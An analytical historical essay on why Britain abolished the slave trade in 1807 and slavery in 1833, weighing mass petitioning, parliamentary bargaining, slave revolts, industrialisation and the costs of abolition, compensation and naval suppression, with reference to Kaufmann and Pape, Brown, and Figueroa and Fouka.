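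The slave trade also had a royal spokesman, the Duke of Clarence, the king's third son, who had visited Jamaica as a young naval officer. *Royal Attitudes to the Atlantic Slave Trade and Abolition* (2023) describes him presenting nine petitions against two bills in 1799 and repeating the merchants' arguments almost word for word in the Lords. The Jamaica Assembly thanked him with a silver-gilt service decorated with the heads of enslaved Africans.

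The lobby's first argument was about property. The Jamaica Assembly said that planters had emigrated under Acts of Parliament that promised them African labour. It argued that they had committed no crime, so the nation could not fairly ask them to bear the loss without compensation. The lobby also argued that Parliament had no right to interfere in the colonies' internal affairs, that the country needed the islands' revenue in wartime, and that abolition would endanger the islands' security. Clarence called the planters "fellow-subjects" in answer to the abolitionists' description of Africans as fellow creatures.

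A promise to reform served the planters better than any of this. In 1797 Charles Ellis, an absentee planter, persuaded the Commons to ask the colonial legislatures to improve living conditions on the plantations, supposedly so that the trade would one day be unnecessary. A few months earlier, a secret report by the planters' side had recommended such steps as a way to oppose Wilberforce. When the government asked about progress in 1804, only Barbados had attempted even token legislation. Mullen reports Dale Porter's judgement that Ellis's motion held back abolition bills until 1804.

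Anthis and Anthis argue that small reforms are more likely to build momentum than complacency, provided campaigners present them as steps towards abolition and the industry fails to carry them out in full. Ellis's reform fits this argument poorly, because the planters carried out almost none of it and it still helped them keep the trade for another decade. Wilberforce and his ally Charles James Fox had opposed it from the start as a trick, but members who wanted to wait could cite it as a reason.

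### The war measure of 1806

The Commons passed an abolition bill in 1804, but Pitt's cabinet put the matter off for a year. In 1805 a new bill lost by 77 votes to 70. Pitt had often voted for abolition but had never made it government policy, and several of his ministers opposed it.

After Pitt died in January 1806, Lord Grenville, a supporter of abolition, became prime minister in a coalition with Fox. Their ministry first proposed a partial ban, which would stop British traders from supplying captives to foreign colonies and to the islands that Britain had captured during the war. It defended the ban on military grounds, arguing that Britain would probably have to return the captured islands when peace came, so every captive landed there would strengthen France.

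Kaufmann and Pape call this national-interest argument a "thin pretense that fooled no one". When an opponent in the Lords accused Grenville of disguising abolition as national interest, Grenville replied that he would be glad of the abolition if the charge were true. Even so, the argument gave members who disliked the campaigners a patriotic reason to vote with them, and anyone who defended this part of the trade had to defend supplying an enemy's plantations with labour.

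The war argument was not enough by itself. Wilberforce had already tried it in 1794, when Britain was at war. The Commons passed a bill to stop the supply of captives to foreign colonies by 56 votes to 38, but the Lords would not accept it. According to Porter, most peers opposed any partial ban while the main question was unsettled, even if that meant supplying an enemy. The change of government mattered more, because by 1806 a prime minister who sat in the Lords was asking them for the same ban.

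The Act of May 1806 made the general ban easier to pass. It had already closed most of the British trade, so the merchants had less to defend in 1807. Parliament had also shown that it would restrict the trade without the colonial legislatures' consent, which Dundas had insisted on.

The election of November 1806 strengthened the ministry further. Even Liverpool, the centre of the trade, replaced Banastre Tarleton, the trade's best-known defender in the Commons, with an abolitionist. In 1807 only 16 members voted against the ban in principle, compared with 74 against the bill of 1796. The royal family still opposed the ban. Wilberforce noted in his diary that Clarence and another of the king's sons had declared against the bill, and that people took them to speak for the whole family.

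Changes in the war also helped the campaign. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, so abolition no longer looked like a French idea, and the victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had removed the threat of invasion. According to an essay in New Left Review, a left-wing British journal, the ban gave ministers a noble war aim to offer a tired public just as societies campaigning for peace were gaining support. Ministers also knew that the U.S. Congress was likely to end American slave imports in 1808 and did not want the Americans to claim the moral credit.

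### From milder treatment to emancipation

Abolitionists had expected planters to treat enslaved people better once they could no longer replace them. By the early 1820s they had concluded that this had not happened, and in 1823 they began a campaign for gradual emancipation. The government defeated their proposal in the Commons and offered instead to regulate how planters treated the enslaved, with freedom to follow at some unstated time and with due regard for property. As in 1797, ministers relied on the colonial legislatures to make the changes, and the planters who dominated those legislatures did very little.

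In August 1823 thousands of enslaved people in Demerara rebelled. Many believed that the authorities in London had granted them rights that their owners were withholding. The colony's rulers crushed the revolt and condemned John Smith, an English missionary, to death for encouraging it. Smith died in prison while awaiting the king's decision.

The New Left Review essay credits the Demerara revolt, and an earlier one in Barbados, with turning abolitionists' attention to slavery in Britain's own colonies. The dates do not fully support this for Demerara. *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998) traces the campaign's revival to 1821 and 1822, and the new national society was already at work when the revolt broke out. The revolt gave the existing campaign a martyr and new grievances, and another round of petitions followed in 1824.

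For several years the demands stayed modest. Plymouth's abolitionists met in 1826 to ask for the "mitigation" of slavery, and Huzzey thinks they chose this aim to attract the widest support. Jones argues that activists outside London developed the ideas and methods of the final campaign in the 1820s, and that by the 1830s they had become its most uncompromising wing. By 1831 the national society was connected to 1,300 local ones.

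The campaign's social base also shifted towards religious Dissenters. Dissenting congregations openly sponsored fewer than 5 per cent of antislavery petitions before 1826, but 70 per cent in 1830 and 1831. Dissenters had their own grievances against the Church of England, which collected rates from them and controlled where they could marry, and many of them saw colonial slavery as part of the same corrupt system. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Lords received abolition petitions from "a great Number of Places" on 7 May 1833. In the same sitting they received a petition from the Dissenters of Bocking, who wanted relief from church rates and the right to marry outside the Church.

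At Christmas 1831 enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled on a much larger scale than in Demerara. Militias led by planters killed hundreds of them, and tried and failed to court-martial two missionaries. The militias also burned Baptist and Methodist churches, while Baptists and Methodists in Britain were organising petitions.

The Reform Act of 1832 meanwhile took seats from small boroughs, many of which wealthy patrons controlled, and gave them to growing towns. It also gave the vote to more middle-class men. Dissenters were more likely than other people to be middle-class and to live in those towns. They made up an estimated 21 per cent of the new electorate, although their three largest denominations contained only about 6 per cent of adults in the mid-1830s.

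Abolitionists asked candidates to pledge to vote for abolition and published lists of those who agreed and those who refused. Between 140 and 200 pledged candidates won seats in December 1832. The hard core of the West India interest in the Commons fell from between 35 and 56 MPs in the mid-1820s to between 12 and 19.

The new Parliament still moved slowly. The government set a date for its bill only after Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had succeeded Wilberforce as leader in the Commons, threatened in April 1833 to introduce his own motion. More than 300 delegates from antislavery societies then met in London and marched to Downing Street. On 14 May, the day ministers presented their plan, Buxton brought in a petition signed only by women. *Anti-Slavery Petitions in England*, published in August 1833 in the American abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator*, put the number of names at 179,000.

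The planters could no longer stop emancipation, but they could still influence its terms. Most abolitionists opposed compensating slave owners because they denied that anyone could own a person. A Parliament of property owners paid the compensation anyway, to avoid setting a precedent for taking property without payment. The Act also tied the freed people to the estates for several more years.

### Did mass pressure force Parliament to act?

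The events of 1833 and 1838 support this reading best. In 1833 petitions carried almost twice as many signatures as there were eligible voters, and members of Parliament had made pledges to voters who could remove them. In March 1838 the leaders of both main parties opposed a motion to end apprenticeship immediately, but 215 of the 484 members who voted supported it. After another round of meetings and petitions, the government gave way.

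Mass pressure explains 1807 less well. The great petition drive against the slave trade came in 1792, and no campaign of that size preceded the votes of 1806 and 1807. The petitions had a slower effect. People noticed in 1792 that more men had signed them than had voted for the Parliament that received them, and politicians of all parties came to expect that abolition would pass eventually. When Grenville took office, abolition was popular and needed only a government willing to pass it. Mass pressure explains why ministers could take up abolition, but not why the Lords blocked it for fourteen years and then let it through.

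### Did a committed minority hold the balance?

Kaufmann and Pape think bargaining between parties explains how the campaign became law. Politicians often trade votes, each supporting the other's favourite measure, which Americans call logrolling. Abolitionists in the Commons, whom opponents mocked as "the Saints", could not trade this way because they agreed on little besides slavery, and their religious beliefs did not allow them to compromise on it. A party that wanted the credit of standing with them had to give them what they asked for. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll".

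A moral campaign is likely to become law when rulers feel insecure, when the cause would make them look more legitimate without upsetting the balance of power at home, and when the activists could plausibly support more than one party. Abolition met these conditions in 1807. Conservatives wanted to appear responsive to the public, and the other popular reforms would have done them more political harm. Reform of the Commons threatened members' own seats, and the king refused to consider equal rights for Catholics, an issue that brought down Grenville's ministry just after the ban passed. The costs of ending the slave trade fell mostly on a small group with interests overseas.

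This explains the timing of 1807 better than mass pressure does, because about thirty reliable votes in the Commons could never have carried the ban alone. It explains the 1790s less well. Conservative rulers were never more frightened than in the years after 1792, when they banned large meetings and arrested reformers. If insecurity makes elites bargain, they should have bargained then. Kaufmann and Pape reply that abolition had become associated with revolutionary France, so conceding it looked dangerous. That is convincing, but it means fear can lead elites either to concede or to refuse, depending on whether the cause itself looks safe.

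The balance of power mattered less in 1833 than the theory suggests, because the Whigs won the 1832 election by such a large margin that no small group held the deciding votes in the Commons. The Dissenters' strength lay in the constituencies. Wesleyan Methodists, about 8 per cent of the electorate, usually leaned conservative, but in the early 1830s they voted mainly on slavery. Politicians had reason to fear losing such voters for years.

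Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge that the British case cannot show how far their theory applies elsewhere, because they built the theory from it. Their account also gives little weight to the enslaved, treating their revolts mainly as events in which the planters discredited themselves.

### Did revolts make slavery too dangerous to keep?

The Saint-Domingue revolution, which began in 1791, destroyed the richest sugar colony in the Americas and showed that enslaved people could win. At first, it prolonged the British slave trade. Opponents of reform said it would provoke the same violence in British islands. British ministers tried to seize the French colony, and some who expected them to succeed wanted to keep the trade open to supply its estates with enslaved workers.

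Because of revolt and war, the army also needed soldiers who could survive in the Caribbean, and between 1795 and 1808 it bought about 13,400 enslaved men from slave traders for its West India regiments. That made the British state the largest single buyer of captives while Parliament was debating whether to ban the trade. Dundas, by then secretary for war, ran the policy and opposed abolition partly to protect it.

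Haiti began to help abolition only after its people had won. They defeated Napoleon's army and declared independence in 1804, which ended British hopes of owning the colony and made Haiti in effect an ally against France. Ten years later, news spread that the powers that had defeated Napoleon meant to hand Haiti back to France, and public outcry in Britain led ministers to drop the idea.

The case is stronger for 1833. Buxton warned the Commons in 1832 that if Parliament did not abolish slavery, it would end in civil war in the colonies, and that the people of England would side with the slaves. After the revolt in Jamaica, members could not dismiss this as rhetoric. The revolt also discredited the 1823 policy of relying on planters to improve conditions voluntarily, because planters responded by burning churches.

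But revolts did not weaken slavery everywhere. In August 1831, four months before the Jamaican rising, Nat Turner led a rebellion in Virginia. The state legislature, controlled by its slaveholding members, responded by tightening the slave laws. Jamaica's slaveholders answered to a Parliament 4,000 miles away, where they had almost no seats left and which Dissenting voters had just helped elect. Both revolts made slavery more dangerous, but only Britain's lawmakers stood to lose more by keeping it than by ending it.

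## Did the conviction itself come from economic change?

The campaign drew on the belief that slavery was wrong, which few Britons had acted on before the 1780s. That belief spread in the same decades as factory industry, so historians who accept that slavery was still profitable have asked whether capitalism also produced the opposition to it. If it did, the abolitionists won partly because a newer and larger industry did not need slavery and had enriched people who disliked it.

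### Wage labour and the market

David Brion Davis proposed one link in *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975). Quakers and other Dissenters were prominent both in early British industry and in the campaign against the slave trade, when conditions in English factories were oppressive. Davis argued that by treating slavery as the great wrong, abolitionists made wage labour look like freedom. They spread free-labour ideology, the belief that wage labour is both morally better and more productive than slavery, and this suited factory owners. Davis thought the cause could serve manufacturers without their intending it. Some readers took him to mean that capitalists had plotted to distract their workers, but *Slavery in the Modern World*, a review in The Nation, denies that he meant this.

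Thomas Haskell suggested a different link in a two-part essay of 1985. He thought markets changed how people reasoned, whatever their class. A merchant who trades over long distances has to keep promises, plan months ahead and foresee the remote effects of his actions. Someone used to thinking this way can also see that buying sugar in Plymouth helps pay for a slaving voyage, and that refusing to buy it might help stop the next one. He then sees a distant cruelty less as a misfortune and more as something he is partly responsible for.

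Davis and the historian John Ashworth answered Haskell in the *American Historical Review*, and Haskell replied. *The Antislavery Debate* (Bender, Ashworth and colleagues, 1992) reprints the exchange with new essays by both critics. Much of the argument was about whether class interest is needed to explain the movement.

Both theories suggest that people deeply involved in capitalism should have been especially open to antislavery. In *Beyond and against capitalism*, Stamatov (2014) objects that many were not. French industrialists and merchants of the same period firmly supported slavery, as did Catalan ones a century later. Davis's theory does not by itself explain why only the British and Americans turned against slavery.

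British slave traders are an awkward case for Haskell's argument. After 1750 anyone could invest in an African voyage, and the traders ran complicated operations across the Atlantic. This should have given them a keen sense of distant consequences, yet Stamatov finds that none of them joined the abolitionists. They argued in public about how to organise the trade and complained of abuses and corruption in it, but never mentioned what the captives suffered, so fear for their income may not explain their silence on that subject.

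Stamatov also notes that the abolitionists called on Parliament to end the slave trade entirely, although sympathy for distant sufferers could have led them to ask only for gentler treatment. Several people in eighteenth-century Britain proposed rules requiring such treatment, and a regulated trade would have satisfied many humanitarians and most investors. Charles James Fox told the Commons in 1789 that compromise would amount to the "regulation of robbery".

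These objections show that capitalism alone did not make people abolitionists. It could still have made them easier to recruit, or more powerful once they joined.

### The gap between belief and action

In 1750 the writer Horace Walpole, then a member of Parliament, sat through two weeks of business on how to make the African slave trade more effective. He wrote in a private letter that Britain's colonies bought 46,000 people a year and that this chilled his blood. Stamatov notes that he never said so in the Commons.

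*Moral Capital* (2006), by the Columbia University historian Christopher Leslie Brown, is about this gap between belief and action. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown argues that it took no great insight to see that slavery was wrong, and that most people who saw it did nothing. He compares them to people today who think killing animals for food is cruel but eat meat anyway. On this view, historians need to explain why a few people acted on a common opinion.

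Brown does think ideas changed. Europeans had long justified slavery as a merciful alternative to killing prisoners of war, and by the mid-eighteenth century critics were treating this as a convenient fiction. People also came to value strong feeling, which earlier generations had tried to control. But he gives more weight to the American Revolution. Until then, silence about slavery had suited everyone in the empire except the enslaved. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Neither side did much about it, but by blaming each other both had admitted that slavery was wrong.

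American independence also removed an obstacle. The colonists had been furious about the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea, and Brown infers that they would never have tolerated rules from London about how they treated the people they owned.

After the war, several groups found that opposing slavery also served their other goals. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) gives two of Brown's examples. Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers wanted to strengthen their identity as a denomination. Thomas Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself. Brown thinks only the Quaker Anthony Benezet had no other purpose that mattered as much to him as opposing slavery, though he does not consider the others insincere. Brown told 80,000 Hours that ideals alone were not enough, because the change also had to seem useful to important people.

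Brown explains the timing better than Davis or Haskell does. Wage labour and long-distance trade had been growing for generations, and the slave trade was flourishing when the campaign against it began. He explains less well why some parts of Britain supported the campaign more than others, since the whole country had lost the American war.

### Did industry produce the petitions?

Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, tested whether industry increased support for abolition. They start from a model in which a group joins a campaign if *d* × (*v* − *s*) is greater than *c*, where *v* is how much the group values abolition, *s* is the income it would lose, *c* is the cost of campaigning, and *d* is the amount by which its support raises the chance of success.

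Suppose manufacturers value abolition at £100, would lose £10 from it and would spend £12 on campaigning. If their support raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, their expected gain is £9, which is less than the £12 they would spend, so they stay out. If they become rich and influential enough to raise it by 20 points, their expected gain is £18 and they join, although their values have not changed. The model also assumes that campaigning gets cheaper as more people take part, so manufacturers who join can draw in shopkeepers and artisans who share their views.

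To test this, Figueroa and Fouka took 12,124 antislavery petitions from the Commons' journals for the campaign years between 1788 and 1833 and assigned them to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. No yearly record of local industry exists for the period, so they used two substitutes. The first is the share of each parish that lay over coal, multiplied by England's total coal consumption that year. The second is a measure of how many water mills the parish had between 1399 and 1477, multiplied by an index of English industrial output. Early mills fostered the mechanical skills that the textile industry later needed, and they were built for reasons unrelated to the slave trade. This method compares changes within each parish over time, so permanent differences between parishes cannot explain the result.

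Petitions increased by 19.4 per cent more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none. They increased by 21 per cent more in parishes with ten water mills, the maximum, than in those with none. Controlling for factors such as terrain and distance from London and the ports reduced the effect by about a third for coal and a fifth for mills. Also controlling for Quaker meeting houses barely changed the results.

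Industrial parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities, but they did not petition more in defence of slavery. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that population growth alone did not produce the extra antislavery petitions. This comparison is useful but not decisive, because slavery's defenders sent fewer petitions overall.

Medieval mills might have stood in places that were already different, so Figueroa and Fouka also used river flow and slope to predict where mills could have worked. This made the estimated effect more than ten times as large, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In April 2026 the economics index RePEc still listed their 2023 working paper but no journal version.

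Parish totals do not show who signed. A Manchester petition of 1806, which Clarkson encouraged as a reply to the trade's defenders, is one of the few that survive. It has 2,348 signatures, and local family historians used trade directories to find occupations for 281 signers, including 43 manufacturers, 42 textile workers and 23 merchants. Measured against the 1813 census, 7.8 per cent of the town's manufacturers had signed but only 0.5 per cent of its textile workers. Manufacturers also tended to sign earlier, on about the third page of the roll, while signers with other known occupations averaged the fifth.

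These figures probably exaggerate the manufacturers' part. Trade directories listed people in business, so few mill hands would have appeared in them. Some of the 2,067 signers with no known occupation were therefore probably workers. Organisers may also have put prominent names first to impress others. Even so, 72 per cent of the manufacturers who signed were in textiles, an industry that used slave-grown cotton. They risked little by signing, because the American plantations that grew most of that cotton did not depend on new captives.

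The campaign's first subscribers fit the same pattern. Figueroa and Fouka studied 3,463 men with entries in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* who were adults by 1787, 162 of whom had subscribed to the abolition society that year. Being a Quaker predicted membership best, followed by an interest in manufacturing. Manufacturers gave the most money. Newspapers in industrial districts also printed more religious and humanitarian pieces against slavery, and fewer articles about the legal and financial side of owning slaves, than newspapers elsewhere.

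### The votes of 1833

Figueroa and Fouka studied 546 members of the Commons elected in 1832, of whom 25 were industrialists. They used votes on the terms of emancipation, which were how long apprenticeship would last and how much compensation owners would get. They counted a member as antislavery if he took the abolitionist side at least once. Industrialists were 36 percentage points more likely than other members to meet this test, or 27 points after controlling for party, religion, education, slave ownership and constituency.

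The table gives Figueroa and Fouka's results for the main groups. The last column compares members who were alike in the other recorded characteristics.

| Members of Parliament | Share with links to slave ownership | Difference in likelihood of an antislavery vote |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialists | 4% (one man) | 27 points higher |
| Merchants | 30% | No clear difference |
| Gentry | 15% | No clear difference |
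| Nobility | 7–8% | About 10 points lower, but uncertain |
| Slave owners | 100% | 21 points lower |

Money explains the slave owners' votes and helps to explain the industrialists', but it does not explain why nobles, who had far fewer links to slavery than merchants, were if anything more hostile to the abolitionists. Figueroa and Fouka attribute this to values. They counted moral words in nearly 7,800 speeches from 1833 and 1834. Industrialists used more words about harm and fairness, while nobles used more about loyalty and authority, even outside debates on slavery. But when they compared speeches within the same debate, the difference for industrialists halved and was no longer statistically significant, while the difference for nobles remained. The speeches are therefore better evidence that aristocratic values led nobles to defend slavery than that industrial values led industrialists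 to oppose it.

Concern with fairness did not make abolitionists egalitarian. Josiah Wedgwood, whose pottery firm designed the campaign's emblem of a kneeling slave, ran his own works autocratically. Wilberforce hoped that freed people would become a "grateful peasantry", and he served his guests of colour behind a screen at his dinner for the African and Asiatic Society. This fits Davis's view that abolitionists objected to slavery much more than to hierarchy.

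Figueroa and Fouka tested the conspiracy reading of Davis, that factory owners backed emancipation to distract their workers. Industrialists from counties with more labour unrest were no more likely to vote against slavery than industrialists elsewhere. But Davis's own theory is about motives that manufacturers did not recognise in themselves, so voting records cannot test it.

The votes do not support Williams's explanation either. Historians have long disagreed about whether free-trade ideas encouraged abolition, as Palen (2015) shows in *Free-Trade Ideology and Transatlantic Abolitionism*. In 1833 known supporters of free trade were not significantly more likely to vote with the abolitionists, and accounting for support for free trade barely changed the industrialists' lead.

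Figueroa and Fouka found that petitions from a member's own constituency made no measurable difference to his vote, whether they counted every petition or only those of 1833. Members who had been elected unopposed also voted much like those who had faced an opponent. Both findings are evidence against the idea that members based their votes on the number of local petitions.

Figueroa and Fouka's comparison between members is much weaker evidence against the idea that petitions moved Parliament as a whole. If more than 5,000 petitions in one year alarmed the whole House, or persuaded ministers to introduce a bill, every member felt the same pressure and the comparison would not show it. The government had also accepted emancipation before these votes took place.

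Members were, however, more likely to side with the abolitionists if their constituencies had more Quaker meeting houses or more land over coal. Members whose constituencies lay wholly over coal were about 22 percentage points more likely to do so than those whose constituencies had none. Meeting houses indicate where Dissenters lived, and many Dissenters could vote by 1833, while a large share of petitioners could not. Members may have listened to Dissenting voters, or those voters may have chosen members who already agreed with them.

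The 25 industrialist MPs were too few to decide much by themselves. If they had voted like otherwise similar members, the abolitionists would have lost about seven supporters. Industry could have had a larger effect through the people who organised petitions and elected members in manufacturing districts, but these MPs' votes do not measure that.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

Marx treated slavery as a stage that advanced economies outgrow. Modernization theory, a later and broader idea, holds that as societies become richer, more urban and better educated, they place more value on individual freedom. On either view, slavery was going to end anyway, though the campaign of 1787 may have affected when.

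The philosopher William MacAskill argues the opposite in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he treats abolition as a case of moral progress that did not happen by itself. According to Wyman-McCarthy, MacAskill relies heavily on Brown but means something different by contingency. Brown emphasises the unusual situation after the American war, while MacAskill emphasises the choices of activists in what he calls "a moment of plasticity", when values could have changed in several directions.

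MacAskill keeps a picture of Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who saw slavery in Barbados in the 1720s and spent years denouncing it to other Quakers with theatrical protests. Most people thought him ridiculous. Lay is a good example of individual courage, but his case supports Brown's kind of contingency better than MacAskill's, because he chose to act and no national movement followed for more than half a century.

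Brown thinks slavery could have lasted "well into the 20th century" despite industrialization. He knows of no slave traders or slaveholding society that gave up the business because they had tired of it. He also argues that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force, and that the French, Dutch and Portuguese would probably have had no movements against their own slave trades without British pressure after 1815.

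The claim about British influence is too strong. Pennsylvania and Massachusetts acted against slavery before the London committee first met, and the people of Haiti freed themselves, so none of them needed Britain's example. But the northern states depended on slavery much less than Jamaica or South Carolina did, and Haiti's slaveholders lost their property by force, so these cases do not show that a society in which slavery was central would have given it up as it grew richer.

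Figueroa and Fouka's model suggests a better argument that slavery would eventually have ended. As industry grows, a smaller share of the population depends on slavery, and more people can oppose it without giving anything up. They also cite Seyler and Silve's work on Brazil, where support for emancipation depended on how much a district relied on enslaved rather than immigrant labour. But industrial growth also strengthened slaveholders by increasing demand for slave-grown cotton and sugar.

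Brown concedes that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise. There is strong evidence that the campaign could easily have started later or taken a different form. Slavery could plausibly have lasted into the twentieth century, since it was still profitable in Cuba, Brazil and the American South decades after 1833, but that date is a guess. Historians have not settled the broader causes either. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin discussed economic factors and Gelien Matthews discussed the revolts of the enslaved.

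### How far conviction was a cause in its own right

Conviction was an independent cause at the start of the movement, most clearly among the Quakers. Reformers who were relatively detached from commerce gradually took over the Society of Friends and pressed its rich merchants and manufacturers to oppose slavery. The Society expelled members who stayed in the slave trade. This is the opposite of what one would expect if commercial interests had shaped Quaker beliefs.

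As the movement grew, conviction probably mattered less in each new supporter's decision to join. Stamatov suspects that many people signed petitions because their neighbours did. The industrialists who joined had almost no money in slavery, so agreeing with the Quakers cost them little. Sir Robert Peel, who had made a fortune in cotton spinning and thought the mills needed the slave trade, was the only industrialist to speak against the ban in the debates of 1806 and 1807.

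Economic change therefore did more to spread the conviction and give its holders influence than to create it. Industry gave the Quakers more allies with money and standing, but those manufacturers would have had little reason to attack a trade that did them no harm if the Quakers had not begun the campaign against it.

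## What did abolition cost Britain, and what happened while rivals kept trading?

The industrialists who backed abolition had almost no money invested in slavery, but Britain gave up a large trade, compensated the slaveholders and stationed warships off the African coast for half a century. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that this cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died. They call the campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

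### Adding up the bill

Kaufmann and Pape divide the cost into eight kinds of loss. The last column of the table shows these losses recalculated on the assumption that Britain lost only a tenth of the value of the trade that disappeared, because the people and money in it moved into other business.

| Source of loss | Kaufmann and Pape (% of national income a year) | If lost trade cost a tenth of its value |
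|---|---|---|
| Suppression: diplomacy, courts and navy | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Slave trade, including goods supplied to slave traders | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Carrying sugar by sea | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 | 0.24 |
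| Total | 1.78 as printed (the lines add up to 1.95) | 0.61 |

The difference between 1.78 and 1.95 equals the figure for exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape may have left those exports out of the total because traders used many of them to buy captives, and the slave-trade figure already includes such goods. They do not explain the difference or show how they calculated any of the figures.

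The four trade lines look like the value of sales, which is much larger than what Britain lost when the sales stopped. Kaufmann and Pape put the national debt of the early 1830s at £800 million, or 225 per cent of national income, so income was about £355 million. The slave-trade line, at 0.55 per cent, would then be nearly £2 million a year. British ships carried roughly 40,000 captives a year in the 1790s, and at £50 each they would also have sold for £2 million. Slaving voyages returned less than 10 per cent, so the yearly profit on that trade was probably below £200,000.

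The rest of the £2 million had paid for ships, sailors, cloth, guns and captives. When the trade closed, sailors could join other ships and investors could put their money elsewhere. Britain lost only the difference between what these people and this money earned in the slave trade and what they earned afterwards, plus whatever they lost while moving. Sixty years was long enough for almost all of them to move.

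The total falls to about 0.6 per cent of national income if the difference was a tenth of the trade's value, about 0.76 per cent if it was a fifth, and 0.46 per cent if everyone found equally good work at once. Nobody has measured the true fraction. Some of the remaining cost was a transfer between Britons, since many of the slaveholders whom taxpayers compensated lived in Britain. But the table omits the profits that planters living in Britain would have made on new land in Trinidad and Guiana, which would raise the total.

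The lower estimate of abolition's cost, 0.6 per cent of national income a year, weakens the claim that no other moral effort has cost as much. Kaufmann and Pape compare abolition with foreign aid that did not require recipients to buy the donor's goods. Between 1975 and 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national income in such aid, and Norway gave about 0.81 per cent. If the lower estimate is right, Britain's campaign cost a smaller share of national income each year than Norway's aid, though Britain paid for much longer.

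The historian Alan Lester objects to a cruder use of the table, in which campaigners for a naval memorial in Portsmouth presented the whole total as the cost of the navy's patrols, although only the 0.05 per cent line covers suppression. That figure is about right. The theologian Nigel Biggar (2024), who supports the memorial, cites David Eltis's minimum estimate of £250,000 a year for suppressing the Atlantic trade, which was about 0.07 per cent of national income in 1833 and a smaller share as the economy grew.

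The counts of the dead also differ because they cover different people. Biggar counts more than 2,000 sailors, most of whom died of disease. Kaufmann and Pape's figure of 5,000 also includes soldiers in the West African garrisons, members of inland expeditions and officials of the courts that tried captured slave ships.

The table omits diplomatic damage. The patrols caused war scares with the United States in 1841 and with Spain in 1853, and French anger at British searches helped spoil relations between Britain and France in the 1840s. Kaufmann and Pape link this quarrel to the Crimean War, arguing that it led Britain to approach Russia, which made the tsar overconfident. That causal chain is too long to attribute the war to abolition.

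### Twenty million pounds

The £20 million that Parliament granted to slaveholders in 1833 was about 40 per cent of the government's yearly revenue, according to Lester, or about 5 per cent of GDP, according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. To pay it off, officials expected to need a 4 per cent rise in all taxes for ten years, or about £2 million a year on revenue of about £50 million. The government borrowed the money, and the Treasury made its last payments on the debt in 2015.

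Working-class radicals opposed compensation because they did not want their taxes to go to rich planters, and most abolitionists opposed it too. But Wilberforce, on his deathbed, thanked God that England was willing to pay. Marginal Revolution calls compensation the only peaceful and practical way to end slavery. Compensation certainly made the bill easier to pass, but the planters had fewer than twenty reliable votes in the Commons and could hardly have stopped emancipation by themselves.

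The £20 million grant covered less than half of what the owners lost. Commissioners used sale prices from the 1820s to value the enslaved people at about £45 million, so the grant was about 44 per cent of their value. Fear of emancipation may already have lowered those prices, in which case the grant covered an even smaller share.

The owners also received several years of unpaid labour, because the Act required field workers to serve as apprentices until August 1840, for up to 45 hours a week. The commissioners' total averages about £56 per enslaved person. A buyer who paid that and wanted a 10 per cent return needed the worker to produce £5.60 a year more than the cost of food, clothing and shelter. By this rough calculation, six years of that surplus, discounted at the same rate, were worth about £24, or 44 per cent of the price.

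Under the original six-year plan, the taxpayer would have paid about £25 a head and the freed worker would have provided labour worth about £24, together giving owners almost 90 per cent of the value of their property. Because Parliament ended apprenticeship after four years, the labour was worth nearer £18, and owners recovered only about three-quarters. The limit on hours reduced the value of the labour somewhat, but the short lives of sugar workers raised it, because six years was a larger part of the working life a buyer had paid for.

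In 1837 and 1838, campaigners used the overlap between the two payments against the planters. They argued that the country had been cheated, because it had paid the £20 million and slavery continued.

### Who pays when freedom comes slowly

Apprenticeship lasted four years, while the gradual abolition laws of the northern United States took decades and needed no public money. In *Philanthropy at Bargain Prices* (1974), the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman concluded that such laws placed most of the cost on the enslaved rather than on their owners.

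The price of an enslaved man reflected the work he would do for the rest of his life. The price of a woman also reflected the children she might have, because the law made them the owner's property too. Pennsylvania's 1780 law freed no one already enslaved, so owners lost only part of the value of children not yet born.

Even that loss was small, because the children had to work until they were 28. Assume that a child cost the owner £3 a year until age 12 and then brought him a profit of £6 a year, with interest at 6 per cent. A child enslaved until 60 would be worth about £21 to the owner at birth. A child freed at 28 would still be worth about £5, because 16 years of unpaid work would more than repay the cost of rearing, so the owner would lose about £16.

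If the mother would sell for £60, with £50 for her own work and £10 for the children buyers expect her to have, the law removes about three-quarters of the £10, so her price falls by about an eighth. The owner loses nothing on a man, or on a woman past childbearing. The children supply most of the owner's remaining profit, and their parents stay enslaved.

An owner could often avoid even this loss by selling people to a state where slavery was secure. Edgar McManus, a historian of slavery in New York, estimated the gain from smuggling an able-bodied person to the South at £40 after expenses. The gain was largest after 1817, when New York set 1827 as the date for freeing everyone, because owners then stood to lose the future labour of adults as well.

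Banning imports of enslaved people could make existing owners richer. Martins (2026), in *Capital and Coercion*, used digitised tax censuses to study the Cape Colony in southern Africa. Prices of enslaved people there rose after the 1807 ban, and households kept acquiring them for decades. Martins attributes this to their value as capital assets rather than to a need for labour. Jamaican owners gained less from scarcity because deaths kept shrinking their enslaved workforce.

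### The argument that France would take the trade

In the first Commons debate on the slave trade, in 1789, the trade's defenders argued that if Britain withdrew, France would take over the business. They said Africans would be no better off, and France would gain the profits and the trained seamen. Members repeated versions of this argument until 1807.

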